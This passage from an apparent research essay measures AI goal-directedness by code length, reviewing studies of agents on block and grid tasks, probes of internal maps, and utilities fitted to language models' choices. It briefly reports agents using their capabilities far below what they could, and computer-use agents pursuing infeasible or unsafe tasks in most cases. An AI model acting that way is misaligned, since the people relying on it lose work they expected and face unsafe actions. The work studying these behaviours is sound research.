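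Some descriptions stay short without being goals, though. The rule "always go left" is the same length in every maze. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) would exclude this rule because it defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. There is ice, so it moves in the chosen direction only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter can change both probabilities:

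| Chance of moving in the chosen direction | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | Right |

The better choice leads to the cheese 70% of the time in every row. A mouse that wants cheese should switch sides in the second and third rows, while a mouse with a habit of going right won't. The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, for instance through repeated trials, because even a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to act differently if the experimenter changes the ice for one trial without warning.

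The test can also separate ends from means, which maximum entropy goal-directedness can't do. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues criticize compression-based definitions of agency for considering only what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Comparing the goal with a mechanistic description would probably still classify the rock correctly, because "the rock stays where it is" is at least as short as any goal. Their objection is stronger when the mechanistic description is long. A frozen table of chess moves might be much longer than the goal of winning,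 and it may look the same as a player who adapts until someone changes the rules.

They also point out that a single yes-or-no choice is already too short for any goal to compress. Repeated trials under different conditions help here too, because they produce a longer record for a goal to explain.

The result of the test depends on what we count as part of the system. A thermostat is not an agent on its own, because it won't adapt if someone changes the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training stops, but the training process is. This may be too strict for some networks, which may choose a different action without further training if their inputs include information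 about the change.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms identify every decision and goal correctly, under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and always break ties in the same way. Experimenters must be able to change how any variable depends on its causes and make the agents aware of the change. Under weaker conditions, the algorithms still find decisions but may also label other variables as decisions. The algorithms produce a diagram of decisions and goals, but don't measure how much better a goal predicts the behavior than a mechanism does.

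### How much past behavior reveals

A goal that correctly describes a system may still fail to predict what it does next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far past behavior determines a system's choices in a new environment. They make three main assumptions:

- The system chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model of the world.
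- In the original environment, that model is right about the effects of every possible decision. Bellot and colleagues call this *grounding*.
- Observers can see the results of each decision, including the utility.

Observers therefore already know the goal. What they don't know is what the system believes about situations that have never come up.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, and each patient has a blood pressure reading of 0 or 1.

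| Patient type | Reading | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Observers see the readings and results but not the types. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system prefers treatment 1. If every patient also takes a second drug that sets the reading to 1, the results for types 1 and 4 stay the same, because their reading was already 1. Of these two types, who make up 40% of patients, treatment 1 works for both and treatment 0 works only for type 4, who are 20% of patients. Nobody has seen how either treatment works for the other 60% when their reading is 1.

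In the new environment, treatment 1 could therefore work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The system may believe that treatment 1 is better by up to 80 percentage points, or worse by up to 40. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all of the old data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the system has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

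The prediction would be certain if enough patients had already had a reading of 1. Let $s$ be their share, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the success rates of the two treatments among them. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for everyone else and treatment 0 always works for them. The system must still prefer treatment 1 if

$$s\,a_1 > s\,a_0 + (1 - s), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > \frac{1}{1 + a_1 - a_0}.$$

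In the example, treatment 1 works for everyone with a reading of 1 and treatment 0 works for half of them, so $s$ would have to be above two thirds, but it is only 40%.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the system's model can be slightly wrong about the original environment, treatment 1 might seem worse by up to 55 points instead of 40. If the system instead pursues a proxy that agrees with health in at least 90% of the cases where patients are healthy, the limit is 64 points. If observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, past behavior doesn't rule anything out. Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range.

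These limits are worst-case because they allow for every causal model that fits the data, however contrived. A Bayesian would give simpler models more weight and might still make a confident prediction, but the confidence would come from the prior. For this kind of change, Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition is exact, so no analysis of the same data could guarantee more.

New environments can also reveal what a system believes. If the medical AI chose treatment 0 after everyone had taken the second drug, that would rule out the first of the two models. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) extends this idea to many interventions, such as curing a disease in a population to see how a doctor's treatment policy adapts. With enough interventions, an observer can reconstruct the causal model behind the policy, and the reconstruction is exact if the policy is always optimal.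 In tests on randomly generated yes-or-no decision problems, the method still recovered the causal structure with high accuracy when the simulated agents sometimes made suboptimal choices.

### Counting bits in new environments

An analyst can fit each description in one set of environments and measure its code length in others. Suppose the mouse on the ice goes right in all 20 trials under the original conditions. "Get the cheese" and "always go right" both predict this perfectly. If each gives its predicted move a probability of 0.9, both need about 3 bits of corrections, so the comparison depends only on the lengths of the descriptions themselves.

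We then run ten trials in each of the other three conditions, without refitting either description. The table shows how many bits each description needs to record the 30 new moves, for a mouse that always makes the better choice and for one that always goes right. The third description does not use the goal. It estimates the probability of a move separately for each condition, as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ if the move has occurred $k$ times in $n$ trials.

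| Description | Mouse that adapts | Mouse that always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | 4.6 | 68.0 |
| Always go right | 68.0 | 4.6 |
| Learn each condition separately | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Uniform baseline | 30 | 30 |

The new trials separate the two descriptions by 63 bits, while the old ones couldn't separate them at all. For the mouse that adapts, the goal also saves about 6 bits in these trials compared with learning from experience in each condition separately, mostly in the first few trials of each condition.

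The order of fitting and testing matters because an analyst who had already seen all four conditions could write the table "right, left, left, right", which takes only 4 bits to state and predicts the adapting mouse as well as the goal does. A table written before the new trials would have no entries for three of the conditions and would predict them no better than guessing. A utility function that rewards exactly what the mouse did has the same weakness.

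Held-out environments also make the comparison less dependent on the reference machine, because the machine doesn't affect the corrections that add up in each new environment. The machine's language can still influence which goal and mechanism the analyst initially picks.

Some descriptions make the same predictions in every environment. The reversed planner with the reversed reward predicts the same moves as the original planner and reward, and so does a program with the planner and the goal built in. New environments can show that a description containing a planner predicts better than a fixed habit, but not that it is better to call that description a goal than a program.

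The analyst also has to choose environments where the competing descriptions disagree. In the fourth condition, where both probabilities have changed, the mouse that wants cheese and the mouse with a habit both go right, so ten trials there cannot distinguish them. The analyst has to be just as careful about the system's assumed beliefs. If the medical AI chose an unexpected treatment, the goal description would lose bits even if the goal were right and only the assumed causal model were wrong. Fitting the causal model in several environments before the test makes this mistake less likely, and the goal description's total should include the bits needed to state that model.

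## Tests on language model agents given a goal

A language model agent acts in an environment one step at a time and sees the result of each action. Researchers can write its goal into the prompt, so they don't have to choose among the many goals that would fit its behavior. They still have to find out how well the assigned goal predicts the agent's actions. Three studies address this question, one with agents that stack blocks and two with agents that navigate grids. None of them measured code length, but the results of the grid studies can be roughly converted into code lengths.

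### Return compared with capability

An agent that builds a poor tower because it can't measure blocks accurately may still be doing its best. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare an agent's results with the results it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities:

$$\text{score}=\frac{r_{\text{agent}}-r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{best}}-r_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $r$ is a return (the total reward from a run), averaged over runs. The agent earns $r_{\text{agent}}$, random actions earn $r_{\text{random}}$, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the most any policy within the agent's capabilities could earn. An agent that does only as well as random actions scores 0, and one that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the agent's capabilities.

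Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 7, 8 and 9 cm high. The best tower is 17 cm, and a random pair averages 16 cm. When tested on measuring alone, the agent is accurate enough to find the best pair 95% of the time and the second-best pair otherwise, for an average of 16.95 cm. In the actual task it measures less carefully and finds the best pair only 80% of the time, for an average of 16.8 cm. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain its measuring ability allows, which is 0.8/0.95, or 0.84.

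Everitt and colleagues used four tasks of this kind:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Capabilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
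| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | The same, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without being given the heights | All of the above |

There were three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. Each measurement had random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the agent was told in the prompt that it could measure any number of times. In "plan and execute", each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update had a 20% chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

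Everitt and colleagues estimated the best return an agent could achieve by testing each capability on its own and then running 10,000 simulations per task and setting. For information gathering, each simulation takes a set of real blocks, adds errors to their heights drawn from the agent's own height estimates, and stacks the two blocks that then look tallest.

They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Several made full use of their capabilities in the cognitive effort task, but most fell short elsewhere, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest but still seemed to fall slightly short in the information gathering and combined tasks, though the gap could be noise.

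The clearest sign of slack was that every model measured each block fewer times, on average, when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Repeated measurements matter because comparing single readings of a 7 cm and an 8 cm block puts them in the wrong order about 17% of the time, while comparing averages of four readings does so 3% of the time. In one combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built a poor pair of towers from the single readings. It was more careful in an information gathering run with four blocks, where it measured each block once, measured the two that looked tallest three more times each, and built the best tower.

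Long conversations don't fully explain the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and in a further test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

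Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one version of the information gathering prompt, and in another that its answer didn't matter. The first version improved its towers slightly and the second made them worse, mainly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measured capabilities allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models put more effort into tasks they rated as more motivating and did better on them. The paper treats motivation as a coherent construct that organizes the models' behavior. For the block tasks, however, a rule that names no goal, such as "measure more often if the prompt stresses the task's importance", might predict the effect of the prompt equally well.

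### What the capability score assumes

The score needs a list of subtasks and a way of combining them, but no reference machine. Another analyst might divide the same task differently and get a different score from the same behavior. Everitt and colleagues also assume that a model puts more of its ability into a short subtask than into a long task, and that it understands how the subtasks fit together. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one.

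Combining skills may itself be a skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language model agents fail, reports that agents that get most of their tool calls right still often fail the whole task. One explanation it offers is that agents rarely notice and undo an early error, so the chance of an error-free run falls faster than it would with a constant error rate. The simulations by Everitt and colleagues draw each error independently. If real errors lead to more errors, the simulated returns are too high, and an agent that is bad at recovering from errors will look as if it isn't trying.

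A low score can also come from a competing goal. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which would discourage it from measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt.

The score depends only on returns, which is the bigger limitation for the question of compression. A ten-line program could measure every block once and stack the two with the highest readings. On the blocks of 7, 8 and 9 cm, with the same simulated agent for comparison, it would score about 0.8. Its code would also predict exactly how many measurements it takes, which the goal of building a tall tower does not. So neither a high nor a low score shows whether the goal predicts an agent's actions better than a rule does.

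The eight models are also old. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, as agents that operate a computer, but it measured a different property with a similar name. "Blind goal-directedness" is the tendency to pursue a task even when doing so is infeasible, unsafe or unreliable. The models showed it in 80.8% of cases on average. An agent can score high on this measure and still make poor use of its capabilities. Two models scored 84.4% and 88.8% but often failed to carry out what they had set out to do.

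### Finding a way through a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on navigating square grids. Before each move, the model received the whole grid as text, with its own position marked as A, the goal as G and the walls as #. They prompted it to reach G in as few steps as possible.

The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. At density 0 the grid was open, and at density 1 it was a maze without loops. Arghal and colleagues made ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. They ended a run once it was 1.5 times as long as the shortest path. A search algorithm found the shortest paths, and a move counted as correct if it was the first step of one.

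Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops. Low reasoning effort may have contributed to the decline. Arghal and colleagues used that setting because the model otherwise failed to finish its reasoning on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

They also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes affected accuracy significantly. A fixed list of moves would have failed on the altered grids, so the result counts against any description that ties the model to particular directions. The result is still consistent with a rule that refers to the positions of A and G, because that rule's predictions change with the grid.

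The full view of the grid was important. In trials where parts of the grid stayed hidden until the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes except for running into walls. Arghal and colleagues set these trials aside because they couldn't tell whether the mistakes came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

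### A key that opens nothing

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. The agent reached the goal in all 100 runs and made the best move 98.7% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its incorrect moves were toward it. They suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included a fairly long explanation that keys open doors and that the agent must pick up the key before opening one.

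In the last version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If we treat each run as a choice between the two paths, recording that choice takes 1 bit given the goal alone, because the goal predicts no preference between them. Adding "prefers the path with the key, two times in three" reduces this to 0.91 bits. This saves about 9 bits over 100 runs, so the addition is worth including only if it takes fewer bits than that to state.

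Even that saving may not be due to the key. Arghal and colleagues ran matching grids without the key and found that the model's routes differed considerably, but they don't report how often it still took the same path. If the model already favored that path, for instance because it tends to move in a particular direction, the key explains less than the 67.3% suggests.

### Bits per action

To turn accuracy into code length, we can let the goal description give the model's overall accuracy as the probability of a correct move and divide the rest equally among the incorrect ones. A maze without loops has only one shortest path, so there is one correct move at each step. With an accuracy of 66.6%, the average length per action is

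$$-0.666\log_2 0.666-0.334\log_2\frac{0.334}{3}\approx 1.45 \text{ bits}.$$

The uniform baseline takes 2 bits per action, so the goal saves about 0.55 bits per action. This estimate treats the published average accuracy as the accuracy per action, but Arghal and colleagues averaged over runs, so a short run counts as much as a long one. If the model was less accurate on long runs, the true saving would be smaller.

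In the other grids, some positions have two correct moves. The published accuracies don't show how many, but we can calculate the length for both cases:

| Wall density | Accuracy | Bits per action with one correct move | Bits per action with two correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 0.39 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 0.68 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 0.75 | 1.55 |
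| 0.8 | 84.4% | 0.87 | 1.62 |
| 1 (no loops) | 66.6% | 1.45 | – |

Most of the real values should lie between the two columns. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a shorter code. At a density of 0.8 the model is correct far more often than in the mazes without loops, but if most positions had two correct moves, the goal would shorten the code less.

These figures cover only the corrections. The goal is easy to state, since "reach G" applies to every grid, but the description also needs the map and a method for finding shortest paths. If the method takes 400 bits, as in the earlier planner example, the bits saved over the uniform baseline offset it after about 725 actions in the mazes. Arghal and colleagues recorded 500 runs there, so the goal description would probably be shorter than the uniform baseline even on a machine with no built-in planner.

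Random guessing is easy to beat, however. In an open grid, the rule "make a move that reduces the distance to G" allows exactly the same moves as a shortest-path planner. Both descriptions therefore need the same corrections, however many runs we record, but the rule doesn't need a planner, so it is the shorter description on a machine without one. A reactive device could easily follow the rule, since doing so only requires comparing two positions, not working out where a move will lead. That is a reason not to treat it as a goal in disguise, even though it mentions the distance to G.

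The goal could predict an agent's moves better than the distance rule where there are walls, because the distance rule sends the agent into them. But other simple rules can also predict moves in a maze, such as "keep going and don't turn back". Suppose a perfect agent makes 100 moves in a maze. In 80 of them there is only one way onward, and the other 20 are at junctions with two. The uniform baseline takes 200 bits. The "keep going" rule predicts the 80 corridor moves exactly and takes 1 bit at each junction, or 20 bits in all, while the goal predicts every move and needs no bits for corrections. A rule that doesn't refer to G therefore achieves nine tenths of the goal's apparent saving.

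GPT-OSS-20B was far from perfect in the mazes, so both descriptions would need more corrections than this. Nobody has calculated how many each would need. The published averages aren't detailed enough for this, but an analyst could use the recorded moves, scoring the distance rule, the corridor rule and the goal on each one, ideally at intermediate densities, where the three often disagree.

### Mistakes that make sense on another map

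An agent with a wrong picture of the grid may head confidently in the wrong direction. To see whether this explained the model's errors, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes* (small networks that predict facts from a model's internal activations) to identify what was in each square. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear one on 11 by 11 grids. The nonlinear probe often misplaced the agent and the goal slightly, but its best guess was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids.

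They then worked out shortest paths on the decoded maps and checked the model's moves against them:

| Wall density | Moves correct on the true map | Moves correct on the decoded map | Errors on the true map that were correct on the decoded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
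| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across the five grid sizes, 57.9% of wrong moves would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That seems plausible for the sparser grids, but the percentages are hard to interpret without a control that measures how often arbitrary wrong moves would also be correct on the decoded map. If two of the four moves are correct on that map, a random move has a 50% chance of being correct.

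The second and third columns support the opposite conclusion. If the agent acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the true map does. It does so only at a density of 0.4, by about one percentage point. A goal description that used the decoded map for every move would therefore usually be longer than one that used the true map, even without counting the probe. The decoded map predicts many of the errors, but it also mispredicts many moves that the true map gets right.

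Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking only the most likely position for the agent and for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, accuracy on the decoded maps rose above accuracy on the true map. But each extra candidate can make more moves count as correct, and a description that allows all four moves compresses nothing. A fair test would weight the candidates by their probability and count the bits.

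The study also assumes that the model uses the map the probe decodes. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else, the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. It always changed when they replaced the activations in all layers at once. So information about the grid is spread across the network, and the part a probe can read may not be the part that determines the move.

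### Values fitted to 3,194 decisions

Okcu and colleagues inferred the agent's values from its decisions instead of assuming that it values the goal in its prompt. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs on one 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. The grid has 39 open squares and 142 possible states, which differ in the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open.

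The value of a state is a weighted sum of the model's activations, and the predicted policy is soft-optimal. The method compares values only one step ahead, for the four states that the four moves would lead to. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves the model made when forced to answer at once, and another to the moves it made after reasoning. The accuracies given earlier, 29.2% without reasoning and 45.2% after it, are for states they left out of the fitting.

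If the predicted move gets a probability equal to the accuracy and the other three moves share the rest equally, these figures correspond to about 1.99 and 1.86 bits per move. The second set of values would save about 440 bits over all 3,194 decisions. But it has 8,640 weights, and even at one bit each, stating them would take about twenty times as many bits as they save. A shorter statement of the same values might exist, but it would have to take fewer than about 440 bits to give a net saving.

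Random guessing is again a lenient comparison. Okcu and colleagues note that the moves made without reasoning were heavily unbalanced, so always guessing the most common move might do better than 29.2%. The prompt alone seems to favor moving right. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move a probability of 0.66 when it went on to move right, and 0.14 when it went on to move up or down.

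A lookup table is another rival, because the grid never changed. A table with one move for each of the 142 states takes 284 bits. It couldn't predict moves in the states left out of the fitting, where the 45.2% was measured, but it might describe the full record quite well. Okcu and colleagues didn't report how well either rival would do.

### The planner-trained control

A low score such as 45.2% could occur because the activations don't contain enough information to rank the moves, or because the model's moves don't follow a stable ranking. To separate these explanations, Okcu and colleagues kept the activations and the fitting method but replaced the model's moves with those of a shortest-path planner.

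The planner's moves were much easier to predict. In a separate experiment with a grid of four rooms, accuracy rose from 45.4% for the model's own moves to 96.0% for the planner's. The same conversion as before gives a drop from about 1.86 bits per move to 0.31. The activations evidently contain enough information to support the assigned goal, so missing information can't be the main reason the fitted values predict the model badly.

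The control also shows that the method can find a goal when an agent pursues it consistently, which makes the weak result for the real agent more informative. It doesn't show that the model has the planner's goal, because activations that only identify the agent's location might be enough to fit the planner's moves. When Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the model's own moves in the four rooms, those values favored a shortest-path move only 36.9% of the time, so the fit did not recover the assigned goal.

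Some of the mismatch may come from looking only one step ahead. The method also fixes β at 1 and requires the values to be linear in the activations. These choices serve as a reference machine because they determine which values the analyst can express.

### The belief–action gap

Okcu and colleagues combined the fitted values with probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. The probes give a probability $q(s)$ for each state $s$. If $g$ is the fitted value function and $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to, the *belief–action gap* for the actual move $a_t$ is

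$$R=\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a_t))\big].$$

The agent's decoded beliefs and fitted values can be used to calculate how much expected value it gives up by its choice. In a made-up example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, when moving up has 3.95, so it gives up 1.48. If it learned its exact state before choosing, it would get 5.34 on average, which is 1.39 more than moving up.

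Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268 over all decisions, and from 0.316 to 0.199 in states the probes hadn't been trained on. But the decoded beliefs became less precise. The probe identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning makes the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about the grid more precise.

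The size of that improvement is hard to interpret because Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the same kind of moves they used to compute the gap.

 

Values that predict the moves better tend to produce a smaller gap, and the values fitted after reasoning predicted them better. Okcu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other settings of β, and the gap shrank each time, but that doesn't remove the circularity.

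In three cases the model moved into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Neither the goal nor a false belief about the wall predicts these moves, so a goal description would have to include them as errors.

### Reading the move off the reasoning

A very different way to predict the model's moves is to use its written reasoning. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. At the last of these points, the forced choice matched the final move in all 1,276 decisions they examined. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

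They also gave the model the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. It assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the borrowed reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

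So a mechanistic description like "make the move that the reasoning supports" should need very few corrections. But the model wrote that reasoning, so the description also has to predict the text, or at least its conclusion, unless the text counts as an input along with the grid. In that case, the input already contains most of the answer. This choice resembles the earlier one about whether a random number generator lies inside or outside a system, and it could easily change the comparison by more than the half a bit per action that the goal saves in the mazes.

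Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations, without reference to a goal. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time after reasoning and 41.5% before. They used it to test whether the activations contain plans, and didn't compare it with predictions from the goal. Its accuracy isn't comparable with the accuracies above, because the decoder has to predict the exact move, while a prediction from the goal counts as correct if the model makes any move on a shortest path.

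### Rating scales and fitted rules

None of the three studies compared a mechanistic description with the goal attribution on the same actions, and common ways of evaluating agents don't require that comparison. In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent collected metrics for AI agents in *Defining AI Agents*. For goal-directed behavior, they list scales from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, along with five levels of goal complexity and simple measures such as the share of tasks completed. On the purpose scale, 0 means purely reactive behavior and 4 means robust, persistent policies that carry over to new contexts. A program that always reduced its distance to G would complete every open grid, and a rater who saw only its behavior could give it a high score for purpose even though it is purely reactive.

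Studies of repeated choices come closer to the missing comparison. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared language models' choices with three simple strategies over 100 rounds. A strategy that relies on the most recent outcomes matched 78% to 91% of the choices on average, depending on the model. At those rates, encoding a choice between two options takes about 0.76 to 0.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. To compress the choices better, a goal of earning as much as possible would have to encode them in fewer bits than this strategy, but the models often failed to improve their earnings over the rounds.

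Other studies fit several models to the same choices and compare them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each fitted parameter to twice the negative log likelihood. Half the BIC is roughly a code length in nats. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used BIC to compare models of decisions made in pairs. A model that takes the other party into account had the lowest BIC for 53% of the language model agents and 68% of the people. For people, its BIC averaged 26.2 lower than that of a model based on social influence, a difference of about 19 bits per person. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) used BIC to compare versions of a reward-learning model that differed in their learning rates and in whether they treated rewards as absolute or relative. All of those versions learn from rewards, so the comparison can't show whether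 a description without rewards would do better.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits one model that combines preferences over outcomes with limited planning, random lapses and a tendency to repeat the last action. An analyst could turn this model into a mechanistic description by setting the preferences to zero and keeping the tendency to repeat, then score that description on the same actions.

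A well-designed task can make the two kinds of description disagree more often. *CogBench* (2024) includes a task from psychology in which an agent looking for treasure first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage, but 30% of the time it leads to the other option's stage. Suppose the agent picks the first option, lands in the second option's usual stage, and finds treasure there. An agent that repeats whatever led to treasure will pick the first option again, while one that plans ahead will pick the second, because it is more likely to lead back to the treasure. Each time this happens, the test gains a choice that the two descriptions predict differently. In an open grid, by contrast, the goal and the distance rule predict the same moves.

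## Goals inferred from language models' choices

The grid agents had a goal in their prompts. Researchers can also leave the goal unspecified, ask a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and look for a utility function that predicts its choices. Okcu and colleagues similarly fitted values to moves in a grid, but here the choices are answers to questions and usually have no consequences.

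### Fitting scores to outcomes

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some, mostly pairs whose outcomes had scored similarly up to that point.

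Their noisy-choice model is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome $x$ has a utility that varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\big((m_x - m_y)/\sqrt{v_x + v_y}\,\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model predicts $x$ 84% of the time. With variances of 2, it predicts $x$ only 69% of the time.

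Such scores can fit well only if the answers are fairly consistent. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. More capable models produced fewer cycles, and the rate was below 1% for the largest. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and the fitted scores predicted their held-out choices more accurately.

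Later studies found similar regularity in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted the same kind of scores to seven models in four domains, including policies and lives saved in different countries. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings that five models gave directly with rankings calculated from their pairwise choices. The rank correlations were 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

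### What a ranking saves

With $n$ outcomes there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of answers grows much faster than the number of scores. Under the uniform baseline, each answer takes 1 bit. A ranking takes $\log_2 n!$ bits and predicts every answer if none contradicts it.

| Outcomes | Pairwise answers (1 bit each) | Bits to state a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 21.8 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 214 |
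| 500 | 124,750 | 3,767 |

Exceptions reduce the saving quickly when there are few outcomes. With ten outcomes and two answers that contradict the ranking, stating the number of exceptions takes 5.5 bits and identifying them takes 10, for a total of 37.3 bits including the ranking. With five exceptions, the total is 47.5 bits, which is longer than the list of answers.

With 500 outcomes, a ranking can mispredict a much larger share of answers and still shorten the record. If it predicted 94.4% of the answers, each answer would need about 0.31 bits of correction, and the ranking and corrections together would take about 42,600 bits instead of 124,750. Thurstone scores take more bits than a ranking, about 8,000 at 8 bits for each mean and variance, but they also predict which answers are likely to vary.

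A single ranking can compress a model's choices, but it doesn't require a goal. Any system that gives each option a number and picks the higher one produces answers without cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models which of two people a runaway car should hit and which of two cities has more inhabitants. They fitted a mixture of rankings to the answers of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, and on both questions nearly all the weight went to one ranking. Nobody would conclude from the city result that the model wants cities to be large. The goal interpretation comes from the question's wording ("which would you prefer?"), and the ranking fits equally well without it.

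### Neutral answers and option order

In one of the most widely discussed results from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the country comparisons with a five-point scale that included "no preference". GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair of the 11 countries. When they removed the neutral option, a hierarchy of countries appeared again. They conclude that the answers depend largely on how the question is asked.

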